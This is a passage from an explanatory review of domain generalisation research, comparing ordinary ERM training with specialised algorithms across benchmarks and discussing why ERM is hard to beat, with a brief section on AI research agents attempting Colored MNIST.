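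Kolesnikov (2023), in *Wild-Tab*, tested methods on tables of numbers, for which there were no established pretrained networks or strong augmentations. One task was to predict the power consumption of cargo ships, with simulated and real versions of the data and domains defined by wind speed and time. The other was to predict air temperature in new climates and at later times. The table shows the mean absolute error of ERM and four other methods in the new domains (lower is better).

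| Method | Ships, simulated (kW) | Ships, real (kW) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 932 ± 16 | 1,576 ± 133 | 1.741 ± 0.008 |
| CORAL | 916 ± 8 | 1,679 ± 184 | 1.741 ± 0.005 |
| GroupDRO | 934 ± 15 | 1,784 ± 63 | 1.734 ± 0.016 |
| EQRM | 950 ± 12 | 1,627 ± 149 | 1.761 ± 0.003 |
| DANN | 1,029 ± 63 | 1,714 ± 78 | 1.770 ± 0.014 |

EQRM minimises a chosen quantile of the risks across domains, a compromise between the average and worst risk. None of the four methods clearly beat ERM on any dataset, although there was plenty of room to improve. On the real ship data, ERM's error was 58% higher in the new domain than in the familiar ones, and on the weather data it was 29% higher. Pretraining and augmentation therefore can't be the only reasons ERM is hard to beat.

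The ship data also show that a validation domain can be misleading. On the real ships, ERM's error was lower in the new wind conditions used for validation (628 kW) than in familiar ones (1,002 kW). In the final test, its error was higher in new conditions (1,576 kW) than in familiar ones (996 kW).

### Video, sound and vibration

Some newer algorithms are designed for several kinds of signal at once, such as video with sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied DomainBed's approach to ERM and eight of these algorithms. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 combinations of training and test domains, and chose settings using validation data from the training domains.

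EPIC-Kitchens contains first-person videos of actions in three kitchens. In HAC, humans, animals and cartoon characters perform the same seven actions. A third dataset, used for diagnosing faults, records the vibration and sound of motors under four operating conditions. The last task is to judge from video, sound and text whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative. The table shows mean accuracy over the hidden domains, using video and sound for the two action datasets.

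| Method | EPIC-Kitchens | HAC | Motor faults | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.8% | 68.9% | 69.9% | 65.6% |
| MOOSA | 63.8% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| JAT | 63.0% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 66.1% |
| MBCD | 64.9% | 70.2% | 69.1% | 62.3% |
| Trained on the test domain | 71.1% | 92.8% | 99.9% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods bring only marginal gains and that none is consistently best. Both the rankings and the size of the gains vary a lot. For example, MBCD had the highest accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens but the lowest on motor faults, where it was worse than ERM.

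But "marginal" understates some of their results. On each action dataset, they also tested three combinations of signals other than video with sound. Together with the results in the table, this gives ten comparisons of mean accuracy. MOOSA, JAT and a third method, CMRF, beat ERM in all ten. MOOSA's lead ranged from 1.0 to 8.3 points and averaged 3.5. When each hidden domain is counted separately, MOOSA beat ERM in 27 of 30 cases. Eight of the ten comparisons use the same two datasets, so they are not independent, but this is still a more consistent advantage than any algorithm had in DomainBed.

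It is less clear that MOOSA does better because it handles new domains better. It gives the network extra training tasks, such as predicting one signal from another and reassembling shuffled pieces, and it balances the influence of the signals. None of these steps compares training domains with one another, so they may simply help the network combine video and sound, which would also be useful in a kitchen it was trained on. JAT does try to remove information about the domain from the features, and its leads over ERM were smaller on average, between 0.5 and 4.1 points.

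Dong and colleagues also corrupted the test data from HAC. Blurring the video reduced accuracy by 8 to 13 points and changed the ranking of the methods, with SimMMDG falling from second place to seventh. Removing the video reduced accuracy by 37 to 44 points, while removing the sound reduced it by at most 3. A good score on clean data from a new domain was therefore a poor guide to a method's accuracy with a faulty camera.

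No method came close to a network trained on the test domain. However, CLIP, which was pretrained on captioned images from the web, reached 91.1% on HAC without training on any of the domains. On EPIC-Kitchens it reached only 33.0%, far below ERM. The differences between the specialised methods are small compared with either of these gaps.

### Recognising activities from phone sensors

Napoli and Borin, who measured how much accuracy a perfect choice of checkpoint would gain, also compared ERM with twelve other training objectives. They used four networks, and the hidden domain was again either a new dataset or a new position of the phone on the body.

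When the hidden domain was a new dataset, no objective was significantly better than ERM on average over the networks, and several were significantly worse. ERM++ did best, but its gain of 0.8 points was not significant. ERM++ is a refined form of ordinary training that first trains only the final classifier and later averages the network's parameters over time. For new phone positions, no objective differed significantly from ERM.

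These results are for the settings that validation selected. Across all the settings in the search, 53% of the ERM++ runs beat ERM, and the average gain was zero. VREx was much riskier. When the hidden domain was a new dataset, only 21% of its runs beat ERM, and on average it lost 7.0 points.

Changes to other parts of the system did better. Dynamic domain generalization (DDG), which lets the network adjust its filters to each input, significantly raised accuracy on new datasets, by an average of 1.4 points across four networks. But one network gained 5.7 points, so the other three together must have gained almost nothing. Self-supervised pretraining on the training domains significantly raised accuracy for new phone positions, by 1.9 points.

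The largest gains came from combinations. ERM++ with DDG beat plain ERM by 2.9 points on new datasets, and the same pair with a form of pretraining beat it by 4.9 points for new positions. Napoli and Borin ranked 260 combinations by their accuracy in the hidden domains, so the top result is partly luck and probably overestimates what a developer would gain. Luck is less likely to explain why DDG was part of 19 of the 20 best combinations in the two settings.

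### Stronger and weaker versions of the same shift

All these benchmarks test each new domain at one fixed distance from the training data. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) varied the distance by adding random noise to handwritten digits in ten steps, up to a standard deviation of 0.8 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. They trained models only on clean digits and digits with the weakest noise, 0.08.

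They trained networks with ERM and more than twenty other algorithms, then picked each algorithm's three most accurate networks at a noise level of 0.32. The table shows how these networks did at that level and the next two. CAD and SD (spectral decoupling) are two further algorithms from the comparison.

| Algorithm | Small network, 0.32 | Small network, 0.40 | Small network, 0.48 | ResNet-50, 0.32 | ResNet-50, 0.40 | ResNet-50, 0.48 |
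|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| VREx | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 50.6% | 30.5% |
| SD | 81.7% | 57.7% | 35.7% | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

With the small network, CAD was the most accurate at the first noise level and Mixup at the next two. One more step of noise lowered ERM's accuracy by 30 points. The choice of network mattered even more. VREx, Mixup and CAD were all more than 12 points more accurate than ERM at the first level with the small network, but at least 12 points less accurate than ERM with ResNet-50. Two research groups using different networks could have published opposite conclusions about these algorithms.

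Part of each drop occurs because Li and colleagues chose the networks for their accuracy at the first of the three levels. Some results also vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points for ERM with ResNet-50 at the highest level in the table. The shift is also artificial, but Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated photographs taken in poor light.

They also looked at which parts of the digits the small networks used. The ERM network relied on small local details, which predict the digit well until noise destroys them, while the CAD network relied more on the overall shape. Both were highly accurate on clean digits, so testing them only on those could not have revealed the difference.

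Whether a model trained on the most extreme conditions can handle everything in between depends on the kind of shift. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, networks trained on clean and very noisy digits handled the intermediate noise levels. But training on upright and strongly rotated digits did not guarantee good results at smaller angles, and at the smallest angles it could make results worse. With simulated poor light, adding the darkest images to the training data reduced accuracy on normally lit ones.

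### Occasional gains and consistent gains

Some methods beat ERM in some settings. GroupDRO beats it by a wide margin on Waterbirds, MOOSA beats it on most multimodal tasks, and DDG improves activity recognition for at least one kind of network. Several of the null results come from only a handful of repetitions, which could easily miss a real gain of one point.

The studies do support the narrower claim that no method has improved on ERM consistently across different kinds of data and shift. GroupDRO falls eight points below ERM on iWildCam. MOOSA has the most consistent record, but it needs several kinds of signal, so it cannot handle tissue patches or tabular weather data. The best algorithm for noisy digits depends on the network and the amount of noise.

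We should also expect occasional successes by chance. Suppose fifteen algorithms were each as good as ERM, so each had an even chance of beating it on any one dataset. If the comparisons were independent, the probability that at least one algorithm would beat ERM on all four of four datasets would be about 62%. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, none of the fifteen algorithms beat ERM on all four datasets with diversity shift.

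The studies are not fully independent. Several include Camelyon17, and most use DomainBed's search procedure, so a weakness in that procedure, such as too short a search, could affect all of those. But the data range from X-rays to ship engines, and the networks range from small ones trained from scratch to large pretrained ones, so the result is unlikely to depend on any single dataset or network.

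A method that helps only sometimes is useful to developers if they can tell beforehand when it will help. But Wiles and colleagues found no way to predict the best method from the dataset alone.

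## Why ordinary training is hard to beat

Pooled ERM ignores domain labels, yet algorithms that use them rarely do better. There is evidence for two possible explanations. ERM may already learn most of what the training data contain about new domains, in which case developers lose little by using it. The benchmarks may also lack the kinds of shift on which ERM fails, which would make its good scores falsely reassuring.

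### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted distribution against its accuracy on the reference distribution, and the points usually lay close to a straight line. They first rescaled both accuracies with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The line then has the form

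$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ref}})+b$$

The table shows how well such a line fitted the models in some of the experiments. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that every model lay exactly on the line.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs collected in a similar way (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
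| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

In these experiments, models that did better on the reference distribution reliably did better on the shifted one too. Changing a model's hyperparameters, training it for less time or giving it less data moved it along the line relating performance on the two distributions, but not off it. This favours ERM, which minimises error on the reference distribution.

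A method that helps specifically with new domains should lift a model above the line. Effective robustness measures this lift, as the difference between a model's actual accuracy on the shifted distribution and the accuracy that the line predicts:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}(f))+b\big)$$

Suppose $a=0.9$ and $b=-0.8$, and ERM lies on the line with a reference accuracy of 93.3%. The probit of 93.3% is 1.5, so the line predicts $0.9\times1.5-0.8=0.55$, which corresponds to 70.9% on the shifted distribution. Suppose an invariance penalty lowers reference accuracy to 90.0%, where the line predicts 63.8%. If the penalised model scores 69.0% on the shifted distribution, it has an effective robustness of 5.2 points but is still 1.9 points worse than ERM there. It would need more than 7.1 points of effective robustness to beat ERM. Sener and Koltun's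 SDG addresses this trade-off by limiting how much a penalty can raise the ordinary error.

The line is an observed pattern, and Miller and colleagues leave open whether raising reference accuracy is the only, or even the best, way to improve performance under shift.

### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues propose a partial explanation based on Gaussian data, and a simple case shows how it works. Let two equally common classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ then has accuracy

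$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)$$

If every standard deviation doubles in the new domain and the means stay the same, the ratio of mean to standard deviation halves for every classifier. Plotting the new ratio against the old one therefore puts all classifiers on a line with slope 0.5. A classifier that was right 97.7% of the time in the old domain is right 84.1% of the time in the new one.

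The line no longer holds if the covariance changes shape. Suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses either feature alone is right 97.7% of the time. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features, accuracy falls only to 96.3% with the first feature but to 65.3% with the second. Miller and colleagues found no clear line for some shifts, including Gaussian noise on photographs. The digit networks that relied on small local details also failed once the noise was strong enough to hide those details.

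Camelyon17 is another exception. Models with 95% accuracy on patches from the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the new hospital. This variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Strong augmentation reduced it considerably, but pretraining on ImageNet didn't make the two accuracies more closely correlated. On iWildCam, splitting the data differently weakened the correlation.

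The datasets in DomainBed fit the pattern only loosely. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, trained about 12,000 networks with ERM on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS. Accuracy on the training domains predicted accuracy on the hidden domain well, but networks with the same validation accuracy still differed considerably on the hidden domain. Accuracy on the line can therefore explain why a penalty that lowers accuracy on the training domains tends to lower it on the hidden domain too, but a method could still help by picking the better of two networks with equal validation accuracy.

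### What the distance between domains explains

The classical result from domain adaptation bounds a model's error in a new domain in terms of its training error, the divergence between the domains and the joint error $\lambda$ of the best shared classifier. Vedantam and colleagues estimated these quantities from the features of their trained networks. The joint error was mostly small, as the theory assumes. But many networks did well in the hidden domain even though a classifier could easily tell that domain's features from those of the training domains. The bound was therefore loose, and its terms were poor predictors of which networks would generalise.

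This result also weakens the case for feature matching. If networks can generalise well while their features clearly reveal the domain, hiding the domain may matter little. The frozen features that worked well at a new Camelyon17 hospital are another example of features that generalise well while revealing the domain.

Some other quantities predicted the hidden-domain error better. They included the entropy of the network's predictions, which measures their uncertainty, and measures based on the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the weights. No theory explains why these quantities work. Vedantam and colleagues also assumed access to unlabelled inputs from the hidden domain, which a developer doesn't have in domain generalisation.

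Researchers still use similar bounds to argue that ERM is inadequate. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, bound the error in a new domain by the training error plus one term for changes in class frequencies and another for changes in features. They argue that ERM is insufficient because it reduces only the training error. Their algorithm, RC-ALIGN, also pulls together the features of each class from different domains. To justify this step, they replace the feature term with a larger quantity,

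$$L\,(\text{alignment loss}+\text{scatter}+R)$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the loss can change across the feature space and $R$ is the diameter of that space.

Changing the features can raise the loss by at most $LR$, and the other two terms can't be negative, so the bound is never tighter than the trivial one, however small the alignment loss becomes. Yeom and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks, but the bound doesn't explain them.

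### Benchmarks that don't reward invariance

A spurious correlation should raise accuracy in the training domains and lower it elsewhere, so accuracy on the line seems to suggest that such correlations do little harm. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that many benchmarks contain no harmful change in the spurious correlations, so these benchmarks can't show whether removing the correlations helps.

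*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a condition for a well-specified test. In the test domain, the spurious correlation must either reverse or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

Colored MNIST shows why a small change isn't enough. Shape is right 75% of the time everywhere, and colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled training data. Let $c$ be the percentage of test images on which colour is right. A model that follows colour on a randomly chosen fraction $q$ of images and shape on the rest has these accuracies, in per cent:

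$$\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}=75+10q,\qquad \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}=75+(c-75)q$$

If $c$ is 80, relying more on colour raises both accuracies even though colour is the spurious feature, so the models lie on a rising line. The line slopes downwards and the shape rule does better only when $c$ is below 75. In the actual test domain $c$ is 10, so the line slopes steeply downwards.

A strong positive correlation between the two accuracies is therefore a sign that a benchmark doesn't penalise spurious features. Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found this correlation in most of them. By this criterion, FMoW, ImageNet-V2 and iWildCam with pretrained networks fail, because Miller and colleagues found strong linear correlations on them. Camelyon17 doesn't fail, because its correlation is weak, and Colored MNIST passes by design. For future tests, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend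 looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change correlations in real data.

*Spawrious* (2023), which introduces its own benchmark, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how earlier datasets were built. It points out that FMoW's newer test images don't reverse any correlation found in training. Waterbirds and CelebA contain spurious correlations but have no unseen test domain. Of the earlier datasets the paper discusses, only Colored MNIST has both.

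The choice of training domains also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When colour had its usual link with the label in the added domain, the baseline algorithms still did far worse in the reversed domain than in a typical one. Their accuracies became much more similar across domains when the added domain had the reversed link. The algorithms could then learn from the training data that the link sometimes reverses.

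A rising line can also hide failures within a single test set. Suppose model B is more accurate than model A on the reference distribution. On 70% of the shifted test set, B scores 80% and A scores 70%, but on the other 30%, B scores 50% and A scores 60%. B scores higher overall, 71% to 67%, even though it does worse than A on 30% of the images.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for subsets in which models with higher reference accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. They found some, occasionally containing more than half of the test set. A search through a large test set will always find some such subsets by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for very large ones or for those whose images share a recognisable theme.

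Misspecified benchmarks can explain why ERM looks good, but not why the specialised algorithms do so little better where the correlation does reverse. When Zhang and colleagues reversed an artificial correlation in intensive care records, even the best algorithm did worse than guessing unless the researchers had suitable validation data. A network trained on the test region scored exceptionally high, but only because it relied entirely on the reversed feature, so it would have failed in the other regions.

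How often correlations reverse in real use is unclear. Salaudeen told Stanford HAI, for *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, that researchers tend to assume standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. Salaudeen added that in some critical situations, models need more protection against spurious correlations. Accuracy on the line can't show how often correlations reverse in real use, because it describes the test sets that researchers happened to collect.

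### When one labelling rule serves every domain

A domain label can improve the best possible prediction only if the right answer for a given input depends on the domain. Zhu and colleagues make this precise by comparing the lowest achievable error with different amounts of information. Let $R^*_{\text{pool}}$ be the lowest error of any predictor that receives only the input $x$, and $R^*_{\text{DI}}$ the lowest error of a domain-informed predictor, which also receives metadata $m$ about the domain. If a predictor knew the domain exactly, its lowest error would be $R^*_{\text{full}}$. Extra information can't make the best predictor worse, so

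$$R^*_{\text{pool}}\ge R^*_{\text{DI}}\ge R^*_{\text{full}}$$

How much the metadata help depends on how often the best pooled predictor $f_{\text{pool}}$ and the best domain-informed predictor $f_{\text{DI}}$ disagree. It also depends on the margin $\gamma(x,m)$, the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest labels:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(x,m)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{pool}}\ne f_{\text{DI}}\}\big]\le R^*_{\text{pool}}-R^*_{\text{DI}}\le P(f_{\text{pool}}\ne f_{\text{DI}})$$

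For example, suppose two equally large groups of people label the same sentence. In the first group 90% call it offensive, and in the second only 20% do. Overall 55% call it offensive, so the best pooled predictor predicts "offensive" and is wrong 45% of the time. A predictor that is also given the group is wrong 10% of the time for the first group and 20% for the second, or 15% on average. The two predictions differ only for the second group, where the margin is $0.8-0.2=0.6$. The lower bound on the improvement is $0.5\times0.6=0.3$, which equals the difference between the two error rates.

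Zhu and colleagues call this situation posterior drift, because the probability of a label given the input (its posterior probability) changes between domains. They prove that pooled ERM is then suboptimal, and propose domain-informed ERM, which trains on the input and the metadata together:

$$\hat f_{\text{DI}}=\arg\min_f\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac1{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\ell\big(f(x_{ij},m_i),y_{ij}\big)$$

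The metadata could be an annotator's age, a written description of a drawing style or a sample of unlabelled reviews by the same reviewer. It must also be available for the new domain, so the task is a little easier than predicting from a single input alone.

In most image benchmarks, a picture of a dog is labelled "dog" whatever its style, so the best pooled and domain-informed predictors agree and domain labels add nothing. This explains well why domain labels help so little on PACS or DomainNet, but not why ERM can classify sketches after training on other styles. The theorem compares the best possible predictors for the whole population of domains, while a real learner has data from only a few.

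The theorem also suggests that invariance is sometimes the wrong goal. In the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, a predictor with information about the reversed link between colour and label could use colour to be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for shape. But neither of the usual training domains has this reversal, so the predictor could hardly learn to use that information. Review ratings are a more practical case, because two reviewers may use the same words but give different numbers of stars. An algorithm that removes the differences between reviewers also removes the information needed to predict their different ratings.

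### Label noise and finite samples

ERM's weaknesses may also depend on how clean and plentiful the training data are. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, study a linear classifier with more features than training examples. A few features are invariant, a few are spurious, and thousands are noise. The classifier can use the noise features to memorise any examples its other features get wrong, but each memorised example requires larger weights. Gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that fit the data, so it favours whichever type of feature keeps the weights smaller overall.

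Let $\gamma$ now be the share of the $n$ training examples in which the spurious features match the true label, and $\eta$ the share of labels flipped at random. A classifier that uses the invariant features has to memorise only the flipped labels, about $n\eta$ of them. One that uses the spurious features has to memorise about

$$n\big[\gamma\eta+(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)\big]$$

which is $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ more. The invariant features usually need larger weights themselves, because the true relation is often more complicated than the shortcut. Qiao and Low prove that the spurious classifier has the smaller total weights, with high probability, if

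$$\|w_{\text{inv}}\|^2-\|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2\ge n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

where $w_{\text{inv}}$ and $w_{\text{spu}}$ are the weights that the two classifiers put on the invariant and spurious features, and $C$ is the average cost of memorising one example.

With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.99$, the spurious classifier has to memorise 10 examples if there is no noise, while the invariant one has to memorise none. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the spurious classifier has to memorise 255 and the invariant one 250. Noise has reduced the gap from 10 examples to 5, so gradient descent is more likely to produce a classifier that uses the spurious features. More data widen the gap again, which suggests that a large training set gives some protection against both noise and spurious correlations.

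Simulations matched the theorem. With clean labels, ERM was almost perfect even on the rare examples that contradicted the spurious correlation. As Qiao and Low added label noise, ERM's error rose much faster on these examples than on the others. IRM, VREx and GroupDRO were more resistant to the noise and did better than ERM in some artificial settings.

On real datasets with added label noise, however, Qiao and Low found no clear evidence that the specialised algorithms were better. They suspect that spurious correlations harm ERM less in practice than in theory. Their real-data experiments used pretrained networks, which may already represent the invariant features well enough to use them without large weights. The theorem also covers only subpopulation shifts, so it doesn't apply to new kinds of input.

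Label noise can even reverse accuracy on the line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make reference and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. A model that memorises noisy labels puts weight on features irrelevant to the task, so its predictions can go wrong when those features change. A positive correlation on a carefully labelled benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the same will hold on a dataset full of labelling errors.

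### Gains from improving ordinary training

Some methods have consistently beaten plain ERM on the DomainBed image datasets, and several of them don't use domain labels at all. Cha and colleagues introduced one in 2021, called SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely). It trains a network with ERM and then averages the weights $\theta_t$ from every step in a chosen stretch of training:

$$\theta_{\text{SWAD}}=\frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t$$

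The averaging runs from step $t_s$, when the validation loss stops improving, to step $t_e$, when it starts to rise. Late in training, the weights tend to move around a low region of the loss without settling at its centre. Their average is usually closer to the centre, where small changes in the weights matter less. A distribution shift changes the loss somewhat, so averaging may also reduce the damage it does.

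ERM++ improves ordinary training further through careful tuning and weight averaging. Zhu and colleagues report that its developers found in 2025 that the extra tuning was enough to beat earlier ERM baselines and all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. A specialised algorithm that beats plain ERM may therefore still do worse than better-tuned ERM. In Napoli and Borin's tests on phone sensors, however, the gain from ERM++ alone wasn't statistically significant.

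*Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores than SWAD with a method called DCCL (domain-connecting contrastive learning). Contrastive learning trains a network to give matching examples similar features and other examples different ones. DCCL matches an image's features either with those of another image of the same class, possibly from another domain, or with those the original pretrained network gives the same image. It also trains a module to reconstruct the pretrained network's features from the new ones, to preserve more of the original information.

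The table gives the results Wei and colleagues list for networks based on ResNet-50. MIRO, another recent method, adds a penalty that preserves the pretrained features.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | SWAD | MIRO | DCCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.2% | 86.2% | 88.1% | 88.4% | 89.1% |
| VLCS | 77.3% | 78.8% | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Office-Home | 67.6% | 68.7% | 70.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.8% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 52.9% | 53.7% |
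| DomainNet | 44.0% | 41.5% | 46.5% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| Average | 64.2% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 68.1% | 68.8% |

SWAD, MIRO and DCCL beat ERM on all five datasets. On average, SWAD gains 2.7 points over ERM, and DCCL adds another 1.9. CORAL, which does compare the domains, gains only 0.4 and falls behind ERM on two datasets.

Wei and colleagues built DCCL on SWAD's code. When they removed all of DCCL's own components on Office-Home, they listed an accuracy of 70.6%, and the scores in every domain were the same as SWAD's. About half of DCCL's lead over ERM on that dataset therefore comes from SWAD. With only the two components that keep the network close to its pretrained features, accuracy was 73.1%, and adding the comparison of images across domains raised it by 0.4 points.

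Wei and colleagues also tried using domain labels so that every matching image came from a different domain. This raised the accuracy of the cross-domain component only from 71.8% to 71.9%, so most of the improvement has little to do with learning what the training domains have in common.

### Copied baselines

The table is not a fully controlled comparison, because Wei and colleagues took the baseline results from the original papers and reran a method only when no result was available. Their score for MMD on DomainNet, 23.4%, is the same as in the published version of DomainBed. Their ERM score of 44.0% is well above the 41.2% in DomainBed's first version, so the two rows probably come from different experiments. They also trained DCCL for 15,000 steps on DomainNet and 5,000 on the other datasets. If the ERM result came from similarly long training, that could explain the higher score.

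Augmentation raises a similar problem. Wei and colleagues state that all methods use the same augmentation, but they also say they made the colour changes stronger than in earlier work. Without the stronger changes, DCCL's accuracy on Office-Home falls from 73.5% to 73.0%. That 0.5-point drop is a small part of its lead over ERM but nearly half of its 1.1-point lead over MIRO.

On Terra Incognita, DCCL leads MIRO by 0.8 points. Wei and colleagues averaged DCCL over three runs that varied little, but differences in software, data split or tuning can shift a copied score by that much. DCCL's 5.9-point lead over ERM is much harder to explain this way. This is good evidence that weight averaging and preserving pretrained features improve on plain ERM for these images, but weaker evidence for the ranking of the top methods.

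The benefit was largest when labels were scarce. With 5% of the labels in Office-Home, ERM reached 41.2%, SWAD 46.4%, MIRO 53.2% and DCCL 57.5%. With so few examples, ordinary training may damage useful pretrained features before the model has learned enough to replace them.

None of these tables includes ERM++, so they don't show whether DCCL would beat the best-tuned form of ordinary training. Dong and colleagues attribute much of the progress reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation, and tables assembled from several papers can reintroduce that inconsistency.

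### AI agents on Colored MNIST

Researchers have also asked AI agents to look for improvements on ERM. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight machine learning problems, one of which used DomainBed's code and Colored MNIST. The agents could change the algorithm or the network, run experiments and try again, for up to 100 steps in each of three rounds. The table shows the best accuracy in the hidden domain.

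| Agent | Language model | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM baseline) | – | 22.54% |
| TheAIScientist | GPT-5 | 50.36% |
| TheAIScientist | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.52% |
| AIDE | GPT-5 | 22.54% |
| AIDE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.54% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.36% |

The best agents more than doubled ERM's accuracy, but the task has only two classes, so guessing would score about 50%. A rule that used only the shape would score about 75%. Two different agents scored exactly 50.36%, which suggests that both produced a model that always predicts the same class. Zou and colleagues also chose the best result by its accuracy on the test set, so even a real improvement would have depended on labels from the hidden domain.

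The agents' working methods explain some of the differences. AIDE can edit only one file, and some of its new code never ran. Claude Code stopped after about three of its 100 steps but matched the score TheAIScientist reached with all 100. The language models date from 2025, and much stronger ones are now available, so these results are weak evidence of what current agents could find.

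## Pretraining and whether the test domain was already seen

Most of the image networks in the benchmark comparisons started from pretrained weights, and some of the methods that clearly beat plain ERM did so partly by preserving pretrained features. Pretraining also gives the largest gains on many out-of-support shifts. A network pretrained on web images may do well on sketches because its features carry over to new styles, or because it has already trained on many sketches. If it has, sketches are outside the support of the fine-tuning data but within the support of the pretraining data.

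### Which shifts pretraining helps with

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and 55 pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. For the networks trained from scratch, accuracy on each shifted test set followed a line when plotted against ImageNet accuracy. The team measured each pretrained network's effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy on the shifted test set was above that line.

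Some of the pretrained networks were far above the line on ImageNet Sketch, but none was more than 1.80 points above it on ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs much like the originals. The largest network had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images, so more scale alone would probably not have changed the result.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways to find out what distinguishes the two cases. They trained one type of network from scratch on each version and compared it with two pretrained networks of the same type, which they fine-tuned in three ways.

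| Artificial shift | Difference between training and test images | Type | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half the training images have a tint specific to their class, but test tints are random | In-support | Close to zero |
| Label shift | Classes that are rare in training are common in the test | In-support | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | Only the test images have a tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
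| Flip | The test images are upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

This fits their theorem about logistic regression, in which the initial weights affect predictions only outside the subspace spanned by the training inputs. Some fine-tuning settings, such as a very low learning rate, did give effective robustness on the spurious tint shift. But they generally lowered accuracy on both distributions, so a developer would have no reason to use them.

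Natural shifts gave a similar result. Cohen-Wang and colleagues split ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R into in-support and out-of-support images, and found that pretraining helped much more on the out-of-support ones. Those images are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement, so they reweighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support images. They measured difficulty by how many of the networks trained from scratch misclassified each image. After reweighting, the benefit on out-of-support images was smaller but still much larger than on in-support images.

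Pretraining helped little with either group on ImageNet-V2, where the two groups look alike. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls there because the dataset contains more hard examples rather than new kinds of image.

"Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You" proposes a rule of thumb that pretraining can help a model extrapolate but doesn't correct failures caused by biases in the training data. In CelebA, for example, blond hair is correlated with gender, and a fine-tuned pretrained network was barely more accurate on its worst group than would be expected of a network trained from scratch with the same overall accuracy.

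Pretraining and methods that reduce bias should therefore complement each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on the satellite images of FMoW, where a model has to handle images from later years and also do well in every region. They combined pretraining with deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on data balanced between groups. Each gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave the most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images.

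### Exceptions, and how pretraining can do harm

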